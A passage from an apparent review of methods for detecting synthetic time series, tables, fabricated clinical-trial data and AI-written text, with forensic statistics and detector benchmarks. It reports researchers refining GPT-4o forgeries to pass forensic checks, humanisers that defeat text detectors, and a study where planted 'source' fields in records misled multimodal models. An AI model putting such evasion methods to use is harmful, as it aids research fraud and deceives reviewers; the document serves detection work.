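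On balanced data, an F1 above the accuracy means that the detector makes more false alarms than misses. The 64-step TSDiff test had an F1 of 0.846, well above its accuracy, so the classifier must have flagged many real series. Yet in the SSSD test at the same length, its accuracy was 99.9%, so it can have made hardly any false alarms. If both tests had used the same real series, processing and threshold, the number of false alarms would have been the same, so at least one of these probably differed.

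A difference in how real and generated series are processed would matter most, because a classifier can exploit it. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found that image detectors partly learned to recognise compression, since the real training images were compressed and the synthetic ones were not. Differences in scaling or rounding might have the same effect in time series. *Time-Domain Synthesis of Gravitational-Wave Detector Glitches using Class-Conditional Derivative Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) guards against this by scaling real and generated signals identically before classifying them. It also draws their strengths relative to the background noise from the same distribution. There is no evidence that Disjoint-CNN relied on such a shortcut, but it remains possible because Soi and colleagues do not establish which features their classifiers detect.

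Soi and colleagues chose Disjoint-CNN for its average performance under generator shift, but at a 1% false positive rate all three classifiers detected between 57% and 58% of the synthetic series on average. On Diffusion-TS, the most realistic of the four generators, the InceptionTime network detected 35.9%, 35.4% and 21.7% at the three lengths, about twice as many as Disjoint-CNN. InceptionTime is therefore the better choice for someone mainly worried about that generator.

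### Longer series

Disjoint-CNN's average F1 under generator shift fell as series got longer, from 0.848 at 32 steps to 0.838 at 64 and 0.691 at 128. Its TPR fell more sharply, from 65.1% to 61.2% and then 45.3%. This is surprising, since a longer series should contain more evidence of its origin.

On SSSD samples, the classifier's AUROC rounded to 1.000 at every length. Soi and colleagues conclude that traces specific to one generator remain easy to find in long series, while traces shared by several generators become harder to learn. A shortage of data may have contributed to this difficulty. The illness dataset has only 966 time steps, enough for 30 separate windows of 32 steps but only seven of 128. Overlapping windows would give more examples, but neighbouring ones would be nearly identical. With so little variety, a classifier could easily learn the peculiarities of SSSD and little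 else.

Even 128 steps is short for many practical purposes, since six weeks of hourly readings contain 1,008 values. An investigator could divide them into 31 windows of 32 steps, the length at which the classifier transferred best, and test each one. But if each test had a 1% false positive rate and the errors were independent, a genuine record would have a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. The investigator would need to combine the scores or require several windows to be flagged.

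The forger has a similar problem, because most diffusion generators produce windows of a fixed length. *MarathonTS* (Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 ways of making long hourly series. Some join 168-hour windows, while others generate the whole series directly. Joining windows can leave visible seams and lose patterns longer than a week. Smoothing the seams often made a series less useful for training other models. No synthetic series was as useful for training as the real one, although the best came within a few per cent. The benchmark doesn't test detectors, but its results suggest that a detector might check the joins and look for changes over months, which single-week training windows don't contain.

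### Sample quality and detectability

Diffusion-TS produced the most realistic series in the comparison and was the hardest generator to detect. At 128 steps, Disjoint-CNN had an AUROC of 0.362 on Diffusion-TS output, so it usually scored real series as more likely to be synthetic than generated ones. Soi and colleagues found that detectability generally fell as quality rose, for both detectors and across all four generators.

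Part of this relationship follows from how they measured quality. They averaged four scores:

- the distance between real and synthetic series in a feature space that a network has learned
- the difference in the correlations between variables
- the error on real data of a forecaster trained on synthetic data
- the discriminative score, which is how far a new classifier's accuracy departs from 50% when it tries to separate real from synthetic series

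The discriminative score itself measures detectability, so a generator that does well on it will tend to be hard to detect. The finding is not entirely circular, because it also rests on the other three scores, but four generators are too few to establish a general rule.

Evidence from medicine also links better generators with harder detection. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) compared generators of intensive-care records. HealthGen, which isn't a diffusion model, had discriminative scores between 0.282 and 0.427, so a simple classifier could easily recognise its output. The diffusion model TimeDiff had scores as low as 0.003 to 0.057, close to chance, even though the classifier had trained on output from the same generator, which is normally much easier than detecting an unfamiliar one.

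A discriminative score near zero shows only that one classifier failed to tell real series from synthetic ones. Wang, Li and colleagues warn in GenTS that these scores are sensitive to the network that computes them. The sampling can also matter, so *Stochastic weather generators for high-frequency wind vector time series* (2026) repeats its real-or-synthetic test with 50 different sets of generated wind data and reports how much the accuracy varies. *Generation of synthetic delay time series for air transport applications* (2026) points out that a generator could get a perfect score by copying its training data, so it also checks how strongly each synthetic series correlates with the closest real one. An investigator could use the same check, because a forged record copied from an earlier month might fool a classifier but still match that month in the archive.

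Detection also depends on the type of signal. *Challenges and Limitations of Generative AI in Synthesizing Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) found synthetic heart traces easier to recognise than synthetic skin-conductance signals, which change slowly and have simpler shapes. For heart traces, all but one of the generators had a discriminative score above 0.4, where 0.5 means perfect separation. Hourly emissions from a plant running at constant output may be more like skin conductance, but no published test settles this.

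Forgers can also use generators that the comparison doesn't cover. In the GenTS benchmark, ImagenTime, COSCI-GAN and TimeVAE stood out at generating 24-step series, and ImagenTime, a diffusion model, did particularly well on the discriminative score. Diffusion-TS was only the best of the four generators that Soi and colleagues tested, so the results against it may overstate how well their detectors would do against the best generator available.

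### Untested conditions

Each detector was tested on different generators from those used in training, but its training data included real series from the test dataset. Soi and colleagues call detection across datasets unexplored and vitally important to practitioners. Applying their design to the power plant would require trustworthy earlier readings from that plant and an SSSD model trained on them. It is unknown whether a classifier trained on one plant's data would work at another.

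The published comparison doesn't show whether one black-box classifier could detect both diffusion output and step-by-step forecasts. Until someone tests this, an investigator who doesn't know the generator would have to run separate detectors. Together, two independent tests with a 1% false positive rate each would wrongly flag almost 2% of honest records. Training a classifier on several generators instead of SSSD alone might also improve its results on unfamiliar ones, but the comparison doesn't include that experiment.

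The employee in the example filled a gap between genuine readings rather than generating a whole series. Diffusion models restored missing values better than any other type of model in the GenTS benchmark, where Wang and colleagues removed 20% of the values from short series. A forged stretch that has to fit the real values on both sides might contain fewer traces. A detector would also have to find the stretch inside a mostly genuine record, whereas Soi and colleagues classified whole series as real or synthetic.

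They also did not test series altered to avoid detection. Adding noise, rounding or smoothing could remove the patterns a classifier relies on, and *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) showed that small, smooth changes to a heart trace can mislead a neural network that diagnoses irregular rhythms. A forger may not need to alter a series at all. Since SSSD and Disjoint-CNN are both published, the forger could train a similar classifier, generate a few hundred candidate series and submit the one it scores as most likely to be real. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a time series detector against either tactic.

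## Detecting synthetic tables and fabricated research data

A table of patients usually has no time order, so the detectors described so far don't apply to it. Researchers have instead trained classifiers to recognise synthetic rows from their column names and values. Statisticians also use forensic tests, most of them older than generative AI, to look for impossible arithmetic and unlikely patterns.

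### Why tables are hard to classify

A classifier needs its input in a consistent form. Software can scale every image to the same grid of pixels, but tables differ in the number, order and type of their columns. A column called "rate" may hold heart rates in one table and interest rates in another. Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *Datum-wise Transformer for Synthetic Tabular Data Detection in the Wild*, list 15 earlier models for tables. Once in use, 14 of them can handle only one table structure at a time, and the other can handle new tables only if they share some columns with the old ones.

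The same group had already built a benchmark, which *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (2025) describes. It contains 14 public tables, with between 7 and 51 columns, on subjects such as house prices, heart disease and particle physics. Four generators produced a synthetic version of each table. TabDDPM and TabSyn are diffusion models, TVAE compresses rows into a code and expands new codes into rows, and CTGAN learns by trying to fool a second network. The detectors judge one row at a time, at three levels of difficulty:

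1. Same table: the training and test rows come from one table.
2. Cross-table: the training and test rows come from the same collection of tables.
3. Cross-table shift: the test rows come from tables that the detector has never seen.

At the second level, which mixed output from all four generators, the best detector was a transformer that received each column's values in normalised form. Its AUROC was 0.77, but this fell to 0.51 on unseen tables, barely better than chance. A transformer that read each row as a line of text had an AUROC of 0.60 on unseen tables, but its accuracy was only 52%. One of the simpler classifiers had the highest F1 on unseen tables, 0.67, because it gave every row the same label.

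### Reading a table cell by cell

Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability*, then designed a transformer for the third level. It works as follows:

1. Write each cell as its column name and value, such as "age:54", and split this into characters.
2. Pass each cell separately through a first transformer, which summarises it as 192 numbers. This transformer keeps track of the order of the characters. Without that order, "elbow:201.1" and "below:1.012" would look identical, because they contain the same characters.
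3. Pass the summaries of all the cells in a row through a second transformer, which ignores the order of the columns.
4. Use the result to estimate whether the row is real or synthetic.

Rearranging the columns therefore doesn't change the new transformer's output. On a table of shopping data, shuffling the columns cut the older text-reading transformer's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.52, while the new one's stayed at 0.66.

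A classifier can also learn to recognise which table a row comes from instead of whether the row is fake. The researchers could identify a row's table 99% of the time from the model's internal summary of the row. They added a component that predicts the table and trained the rest of the network to make that prediction harder. This "table adaptation" reduced the accuracy of identifying the table to 89%.

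| Detector, tested on unseen tables | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Older transformer, whole row as text | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| New transformer, cell by cell | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| New transformer with table adaptation | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The cell-by-cell design gained 7 points on both measures, and table adaptation added another 7 points of accuracy. But the experiment had only three rounds, each with different test tables, and the new transformer's scores had standard deviations of 4 to 8 points across rounds. Kindji and colleagues saw an improvement in every round but acknowledge that three rounds are too few for a reliable significance test.

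Even the best version misclassifies a third of the rows. The published results don't include the true positive rate at 1% false positives, but an AUROC of 0.69 would put it at about 5% if the scores of real and synthetic rows were normally distributed with the same spread. The experiments cover only single rows. An investigator usually has a whole table, and weak evidence from hundreds of rows could add up. It could also mislead, because errors within a table are probably related. If one hospital's genuine records are unusual, the classifier may flag most of them.

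They also used the same four generators for training and testing. Soi and colleagues did the reverse with time series, changing the generator but keeping the dataset. A real investigator would often face an unfamiliar table and an unfamiliar generator together, and neither experiment tests that case.

The detector performed at about chance on tables about subjects it hadn't been trained on. Kindji and colleagues sorted the tables into social, financial and scientific groups, trained on one group and tested on another, and got AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51. Replacing the column names with neutral labels and adding noise to some of the synthetic training rows raised the best result to 0.55. Each of these models was trained on fewer tables than in the main experiment, which may partly explain the poor results.

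### Results tables in scientific papers

A detector can do better if it specialises in one kind of table. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, studied tables of experimental results in papers on language technology. They collected 1,012 recent papers written by people and had GPT-4o write 976 more, including results from experiments nobody had run. Three doctoral students judged 50 of the tables and could tell real from fake only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.66.

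TAB-AUDIT relies on a mismatch between words and numbers. A language model can easily imitate the headings and row labels of a results table, but it has to invent the figures. The detector splits each table into a version with the numbers hidden and a version with only the digits. An older, smaller language model computes the perplexity (improbability) of each, and the main feature is

mismatch = perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the words

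on a logarithmic scale. A high value means that unusual numbers sit in a conventional layout. Comparing two parts of the same table also cancels some of the effect of an unfamiliar topic.

Other features describe the numbers directly. The fabricated tables repeated values more often, had more columns that rose or fell steadily, and used fewer decimal places. Numbers in real tables were more often related by simple arithmetic, for example when one column gives the improvement over another. A random forest, a standard classifier, combines all the features and takes the median over the tables in a paper, so a single fabricated table among several genuine ones could be missed.

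On GPT-4o's papers, this system had an AUROC of 0.987 and caught 93.3% of the fabricated ones at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. Binoculars, the text detector described earlier, had an AUROC of 0.683 on the same tables. Huang and colleagues then tested papers from GPT-5.2, which the classifier had not seen in training. The AUROC fell only to 0.883, but the detection rate fell to 21.8%. The classifier flagged about 43 of the 197 fabricated papers and 11 of the 203 real ones.

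Some of the features seem to capture traits of GPT-4o more than of fabrication in general. With a simpler classifier, adding the features for table shape and number patterns to the perplexity measures raised AUROC on GPT-4o's papers from 0.884 to 0.986. On GPT-5.2's papers, the same addition lowered AUROC from 0.855 to 0.825 and cut the detection rate from 17.3% to 6.1%.

### Last digits

Forensic tests need no training examples. Many of them ask whether the numbers could have come from the process that supposedly produced them.

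In a large group of adults, the last digit of a person's age carries almost no information, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits without noticing. A chi-squared test measures the imbalance:

χ² = sum over the ten digits of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Suppose a trial reports 300 ages. The expected count for each final digit is 30, but 60 ages end in 7, 60 end in 8, and the other 180 are spread evenly over the remaining eight digits, averaging 22.5 each. The digits 7 and 8 each contribute (60 − 30)²/30 = 30, and each of the others contributes (22.5 − 30)²/30 = 1.875. The total is 2 × 30 + 8 × 1.875 = 75.

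The ten counts have to add up to 300, so only nine can vary freely, and the test has nine degrees of freedom. Evenly distributed digits would give a result above 16.9 only 5% of the time, and a result of 75 or higher less than twice in a trillion trials.

Such a result shows that the digits are uneven, but not that anyone invented them. A manual blood pressure gauge has a mark every 2 millimetres of mercury, so careful nurses record only even numbers. If 300 of their readings are spread evenly over the final digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, χ² is 300, four times the value for the suspicious ages. Patients who give their age to the nearest five years can also produce uneven digits. The test is also less reliable for small samples. With 30 patients, the expected count is only 3 per digit, which is too low for the usual chi-squared thresholds.

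First digits follow a different rule, Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Bradshaw and Payne (2021), in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, point out that the law may fail when values lie within a narrow range. It therefore doesn't work for adult heights in centimetres, almost all of which start with 1.

Bradshaw and Payne used digits as input for classifiers. They took measurements of 17,156 genes in 100 tumours and made fake tumours in three ways: by choosing random values within each gene's range, by drawing each gene's value from a different real tumour, and by using gap-filling software to replace a real record piece by piece. Classifiers given the measurements were right 58% to 100% of the time, depending on the method of fabrication and the type of classifier. They did worst on values drawn from real tumours,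 where one scored 67% by calling every sample real. Classifiers given only the frequencies of the first two decimal digits were right 82% to 100% of the time. All the fakes came from methods that the classifiers had seen in training, so accuracy would probably be lower on fakes made in other ways.

### Means that cannot exist

The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported mean is possible for the stated number of people. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and a paper gives the mean as 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.47 = 69.4. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 answers can have a mean of 3.47.

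The GRIM test becomes weaker as samples grow. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean with randomly invented decimals has an 80% chance of failing. With 90 people the chance is 10%, and with 100 or more every ending is possible. The test also requires whole-number data, so it cannot check the mean of a power plant's sulphur dioxide readings if the monitor records decimals.

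A mean of 3.47 may have an innocent explanation. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the mean of the other 19 could be 66/19, which rounds to 3.47. If each person's score averaged three questions, the mean would come from 60 answers, and 208/60 also rounds to 3.47. An investigator should therefore ask how the researchers calculated the figure before accusing anyone.

Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, describe a more basic limit of GRIM, which finds nothing wrong if a forger generates plausible patient records and calculates the statistics from them correctly. The same applies to SPRITE, which reconstructs possible datasets from a reported summary. Both tests can catch someone who invents only the summary, but a chatbot can now produce the whole dataset just as quickly.

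### Relationships between columns

Each column of a forged spreadsheet can look normal while the relationships between columns are wrong. In real data, tall people tend to weigh more, and neighbouring genes tend to be duplicated or lost together. Bradshaw and Payne looked at two adjacent genes whose measurements were perfectly correlated in the real tumours. In the fakes made from random or resampled values, the correlation disappeared. The gap-filling software preserved most of it, but several classifiers still detected every one of those fakes.

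In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to generate records for 6,166 surgical patients, at first giving it only a description of each column. The resulting data were unrealistic. Half the patients had diabetes, compared with 10% in a real Korean database, and 19% were in a category for people close to death, compared with none in the real data.

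The researchers then supplied the means, standard deviations and proportions from the real database. This time 12 of the 13 columns did not differ significantly from the real ones, although one of the 12 was the patients' serial numbers. The exception was body mass index, which GPT-4o had to calculate from height and weight. Its mean was 23.60, against 23.32 in the real data. Barr and colleagues do not explain the gap, but drawing heights and weights independently from the supplied distributions would give a mean of about 23.6, so GPT-4o probably matched each column and left out the relationship between height and weight.

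A weak correlation is suspicious only if the variables are closely related in real data, which takes expert knowledge to judge. Small samples can also produce weak correlations by chance. If the true correlation is 0.3, the correlation in a sample of 30 patients will be below 0.1 about one time in seven.

### Differences at the start of a trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive which treatment, so any difference between the groups before treatment must be due to chance. Statisticians know how large such differences usually are. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, explains that these differences are the only summary data in a trial with a distribution known in advance.

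His test computes a p-value for each baseline variable, such as age or height. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the one reported. Under proper randomisation, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test combines them into a single value for the trial. Very low p-values mean that the groups differ too much, and several very high ones mean that they are too alike. The probability that five independent variables would all have p-values above 0.95 by chance is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

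Rounding can make groups in a genuine trial look too alike, because mean ages of 53.6 and 54.4 both become 54. Carlisle allows for this by simulating the possible unrounded values and choosing, for each variable, the p-value closest to 0.5. Treating related variables as independent is also a problem. Weight and body mass index usually rise together, so this counts the same difference twice.

The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that Carlisle had earlier applied the test to 5,087 published trials and found extreme p-values in more than 80. The best-known case was PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of Mediterranean diets, with a p-value below 10⁻²¹. The researchers had not assigned every participant individually at random. According to ANZCA's *Catching the fraudsters in medical research* (2019), the journal retracted the article and published a new version. Carlisle describes the case as the only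 one of his earlier discoveries that did not involve deceit. The test correctly detected a problem with the randomisation, but it could not show whether the cause was a mistake or fraud.

### The fake eye-surgery trials

In 2023 the Italian researchers Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare asked GPT-4 to fabricate data for a trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. The fake results favoured one operation, whereas a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both up to two years after surgery, according to the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*. The biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu screened the dataset for the journal *Nature* and found inconsistencies only after a thorough examination.

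The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts*, by the researcher Matthias Wjst, lists seven flaws in the same dataset:

- It had no missing values, which almost never happens in a real trial.
- Its entries for patients with two treated eyes made no sense.
- Patients' names did not match their recorded sex.
- Too many patients were 17 years old.
- Surgeons supposedly performed planned operations at weekends.
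- A measure of eyesight had only five different values.
- The second and third digits of two measurements were uneven.

Wjst found some correlations between columns suspicious but saw no major flaw in them. He did not expect eyesight before and after the operation to be strongly related. He concluded that a quick check was enough to expose the dataset and that creating a credible one was much harder than the news coverage suggested. But the trade magazine Medical Technology quoted a warning that forgers who found a flaw could ask the model to fix it.

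Wjst then joined some of the Italian researchers to test that possibility. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) describe datasets they fabricated in November 2024 for three fictional trials of eye treatments. GPT-4o produced 12 "unrefined" datasets from ordinary prompts. The researchers ran 304 forensic tests on them, and 103 of the tests (33.9%) found signs of fabrication. The table shows the most notable signs.

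| Sign of fabrication in the unrefined datasets | Number found |
|---|---|
| Patients' names did not match their sex | 12 |
| First visits took place at weekends | 12 |
| Correlations between study variables were very weak (below 0.1) | 12 |
| Ages were calculated wrongly | 9 |
| Last digits followed repetitive patterns | 7 |
| The distribution of a variable had a suspicious shape | 6 |
| Values were not uniform where they should have been | 4 |

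Common sense was at least as useful as statistics here. The names, weekend visits and wrong ages account for 33 of the signs, and a patient reader could have found them using only a calendar.

The researchers then built a customised version of GPT-4o, with detailed instructions based on the test results, and produced 12 "refined" datasets. The same number of tests found only 14 signs of fabrication, or 4.6%, a drop of 29.3 percentage points. Four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. The others still had problems, such as distributions with suspicious shapes.

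The remaining 4.6% may be no higher than the rate for genuine data. If all 304 tests had used the common 5% significance level, genuine datasets would have failed about 15 by chance. This is only a rough comparison, because some of the checks, such as comparing names with sex, aren't significance tests. The published counts cover only synthetic datasets, so they don't give the false positive rate, which an investigator would need before treating one or two failed tests as evidence of fraud.

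### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of this forensic experiment with 2026 models. The closest work is *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation* (Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues, 2026), a study of hip-fracture records. In September 2026, the researchers gave three models summary statistics for 1,000 Japanese patients and asked each for a matching dataset. They told the models to keep the relationships between variables clinically plausible but gave them no correlations.

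| Measure | Real data | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the real means, in standard deviations | – | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average difference from the 36 real correlations | – | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Correlation of total therapy with length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Correlation of waiting time for therapy with waiting time for surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |

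In all three datasets, as in GPT-4o's surgical records, the individual columns were often convincing, but the relationships between them were less so. In Claude's dataset, patients with longer hospital stays received no more therapy than those with shorter stays, which a specialist would notice at once. The dataset also included 24 patients who had more therapy than their days in hospital allowed, even under a generous limit. Gemini's correlations look more plausible, and an investigator without the real data might not question them.

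Gemini's means are too accurate, which is a different problem. The means of a second genuine sample of 1,000 patients would differ from those of the first by about 0.036 standard deviations on average, some 36 times as much as Gemini's did. If a forger copied the summary statistics from a published study, someone who knew the original could detect the forgery from how closely the means matched.

Momosaki and colleagues ran each model once and did not ask any of them to avoid detection. Their results therefore show what a forger might get from a single prompt, but provide little evidence of what several rounds of correction could achieve.

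### The Anaesthesia audit

Journals usually receive a paper's summary tables without the records of individual patients. As an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle checked all 526 randomised trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020 and obtained the patient data for 153. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were serious enough that it would have been retracted after publication.

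| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without individual patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

A typical paper reports five baseline variables, while a typical spreadsheet in the audit had more than 4,500 cells to check. Carlisle coloured repeated values, sorted the columns in different ways and looked for repeated sequences. In one published trial, he found copied blocks of data only after sorting 536 patients by age, height and weight, and analysing that spreadsheet took him more than 24 hours. In another, the authors explained that a medical student had made the data up. Sometimes a summary was enough to raise suspicion. One paper reported 32 percentages based on patient counts, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the chance of that would be about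 one in four billion.

Carlisle's baseline test would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data, because their combined p-values were above 0.01, the threshold at which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had decided to investigate.

The 44% does not estimate how much medical research is false. Carlisle at first requested data only from trials that already looked suspicious. From 2019 the journal requested it routinely, but only from seven countries that submitted many papers. "False" also covered impossible values and wrong calculations, some of which were honest mistakes, and the journal published two such trials after their authors corrected them. Mo and colleagues write that 26% of the trials contained fabricated data, but Carlisle's zombie category also includes incompetence.

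The audit also depended on one person's judgement. Carlisle calls this the main problem with his paper and admits that he was more inclined to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a zombie before, so the count may be too high. It may also be too low, because he found false data on second and third readings that he had missed on the first.

Later work at the same journal supports his main finding. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) found that identifying problematic trials often depended on individual patient data. These trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that researchers supplied data for 59 of 68 trials when the journal asked. The request alone led researchers on six trials to find mistakes in their own papers.

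The trials Carlisle examined date from before chatbots could produce a spreadsheet, and much of what he found was copying. A model that generates new values for every patient doesn't have to leave repeated blocks, so the same checks might find less in a forgery made today. Records outside the spreadsheet are harder to produce. Wjst points out that the fake corneal trial would have had no entry in a trial registry, no written procedures and no backup of the data to show an investigating committee.

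## Checking documents that combine numbers and text

The power-plant employee's quarterly report contains six weeks of forecast readings and a commentary from a chatbot. An investigator can examine such a document in four steps:

1. Score the text for signs that a machine wrote it.
2. Score the numbers for signs that a model generated them.
3. Test whether the text's claims, such as totals, trends and the dates of peaks, follow from the numbers.
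4. Compare both with outside records.

The scores are evidence about what produced each part. Checking the text's claims against the numbers shows only whether the two agree. Establishing what happened at the plant requires outside records.

### Scoring the text

Detectors have become very accurate on English text written entirely by a model. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested them on 36,427 documents, including essays, news and academic writing. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. So did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that received only a prompt and the document. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 texts by people, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but other tests also found few false alarms. According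 to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. But it caught only 70.8% of AI-generated texts in languages other than English.

Small tests can make detectors look better than they are. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. Even with no false alarms in 200 human texts, a detector's actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5%.

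Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 language models reduce scientific abstracts to their key points and then rewrite the abstracts from those points. The detector Pangram 3.3.2 missed 6.5% of the rewrites from GPT-5 but 79.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. The detector flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. Pangram retired this version in September 2026, and its successor may do better.

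Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4%. The largest failures coincided with the largest changes in vocabulary from one model to the next.

Many real documents mix human and AI writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash either polish each one or write a new one from the article. They put the results through a "humaniser", software that rewrites text to evade detectors. The table shows how often each detector flagged the text, and the ranges in it cover papers from 2013–15 and 2023–25.

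| Version of the abstract | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original from 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Original polished by Gemini | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| New abstract by Gemini | 97% | 84–85% |
| Gemini's versions after the humaniser | 2–3% | 4% |

Some of the recent originals may contain undisclosed AI writing, so the flags in the second row are not necessarily errors. If a plant manager writes an honest commentary and asks a chatbot to improve the English, the text has a good chance of being flagged. A forger who uses a humaniser will probably avoid a flag. Karr and colleagues also found that scores tended to fall as the share of words containing digits rose, though the correlation was weak (−0.15 for Pangram and −0.20 for GPTZero). A commentary full of readings might therefore be harder to detect than an essay.

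Detection scores are often ambiguous. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" could be the probability that AI wrote the text, the probability that the writer used AI at some stage, or the share of the text that looks machine-written. Detectors also return "mixed" verdicts. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence verdicts as AI.

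Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose in 81% of the texts that combined human ideas with AI wording, and correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99% of them. That distinction could help an investigator who cares more about who thought of blaming the coal than about who worded the plant's explanation.

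### Scoring the numbers separately

The score for the numbers can come from a detector for forecasts, such as the one by Hou and colleagues, or from the classifier that Soi and colleagues tested on diffusion output. Experiments with medical images suggest that it is risky to instead give the whole report to one multimodal model, which accepts several kinds of input, and ask whether the report is genuine.

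In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on genuine and AI-edited chest X-rays and skin images, each with a short patient record. They kept each image the same and changed only the record's "source" field. When the field listed an AI editing tool, accuracy on genuine images fell by an average of 61.1 percentage points. On one set of X-rays, the accuracy of the medical model MedGemma-27B fell from 97.6% to 0%. Accuracy on edited images rose by about 60 points, but only because the models were following the "source" field.

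Such a label can be evidence, as when it notes that someone edited the image, but a forger can also write the record. When the researchers added the field with the value "Hospital" to edited images that models had correctly identified, the models changed their verdict to "real" in 46% to 75% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. These percentages come from few images, because most models had missed most of the edited ones.

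Telling MedGemma-27B to ignore the field restored the right answer for only 2% to 28% of the genuine images on which the AI label had misled it, while showing it the image without the record restored 92% to 97%. Chiu and colleagues did slightly better with a procedure that replaces suspicious fields with "Unknown" and checks whether the model's answer changes. The newest models in their experiment were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so current ones may behave differently.

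A model can also make no use of the text it is given. In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined three forecasting models that take in a series and related text, such as a weather or economic bulletin. They removed the text or replaced it with a fixed phrase, text from another date, text on another subject, or a sentence that gave the future values. None of these changes altered the average error by more than 0.5%. In two of the models, a column of numbers supplied with the text produced the improvement that earlier work had credited to the text. The third model was no more accurate with text than without it.

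The experiment used one dataset, and all three models used text encoders whose settings stayed fixed during training. Even so, a detector for whole reports could have the same flaw, scoring well on a benchmark without checking whether the commentary related to the readings. Researchers could test for this by swapping commentaries between reports.

### Testing the text's claims

Suppose the commentary states that the plant emitted 1,240 tons of sulphur dioxide, 3% less than in the previous quarter, and that hourly emissions peaked on 14 February. A short program can add up the hourly figures, calculate the change and find the highest value. A total of 1,238 tons might reflect rounding, but if the highest value is on 2 March, the commentary contradicts the data. Claims about trends are harder to test because "fell steadily" has no exact meaning. The investigator has to choose a rule, such as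 requiring each week's average to be lower than the previous week's.

Similar software exists for other documents. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool for scientific papers that compares numbers in the text with those in tables and checks whether totals match their components. *NumTrace* (2026), a benchmark built on company filings, applies three checks to every numerical claim:

- **Value:** do the digits and arithmetic match the source?
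- **Binding:** does the number refer to what the claim says it does?
- **Support:** does an authoritative source back up both?

If 1,240 tons were the plant's total for nitrogen oxides, the claim about sulphur dioxide would pass the first check and fail the second.

Language models can help to find the claims, but ordinary code is safer for the arithmetic. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave models 43 consistent sets of company accounts and 62 with an inserted error, along with a checklist of relationships to examine. In nine of 14 complete test runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the consistent accounts, so a verdict of "inconsistent" from such a model is almost no evidence of an error. The best-calibrated run had no false alarms and found every error when the figures were exact, but only 79% after realistic rounding.

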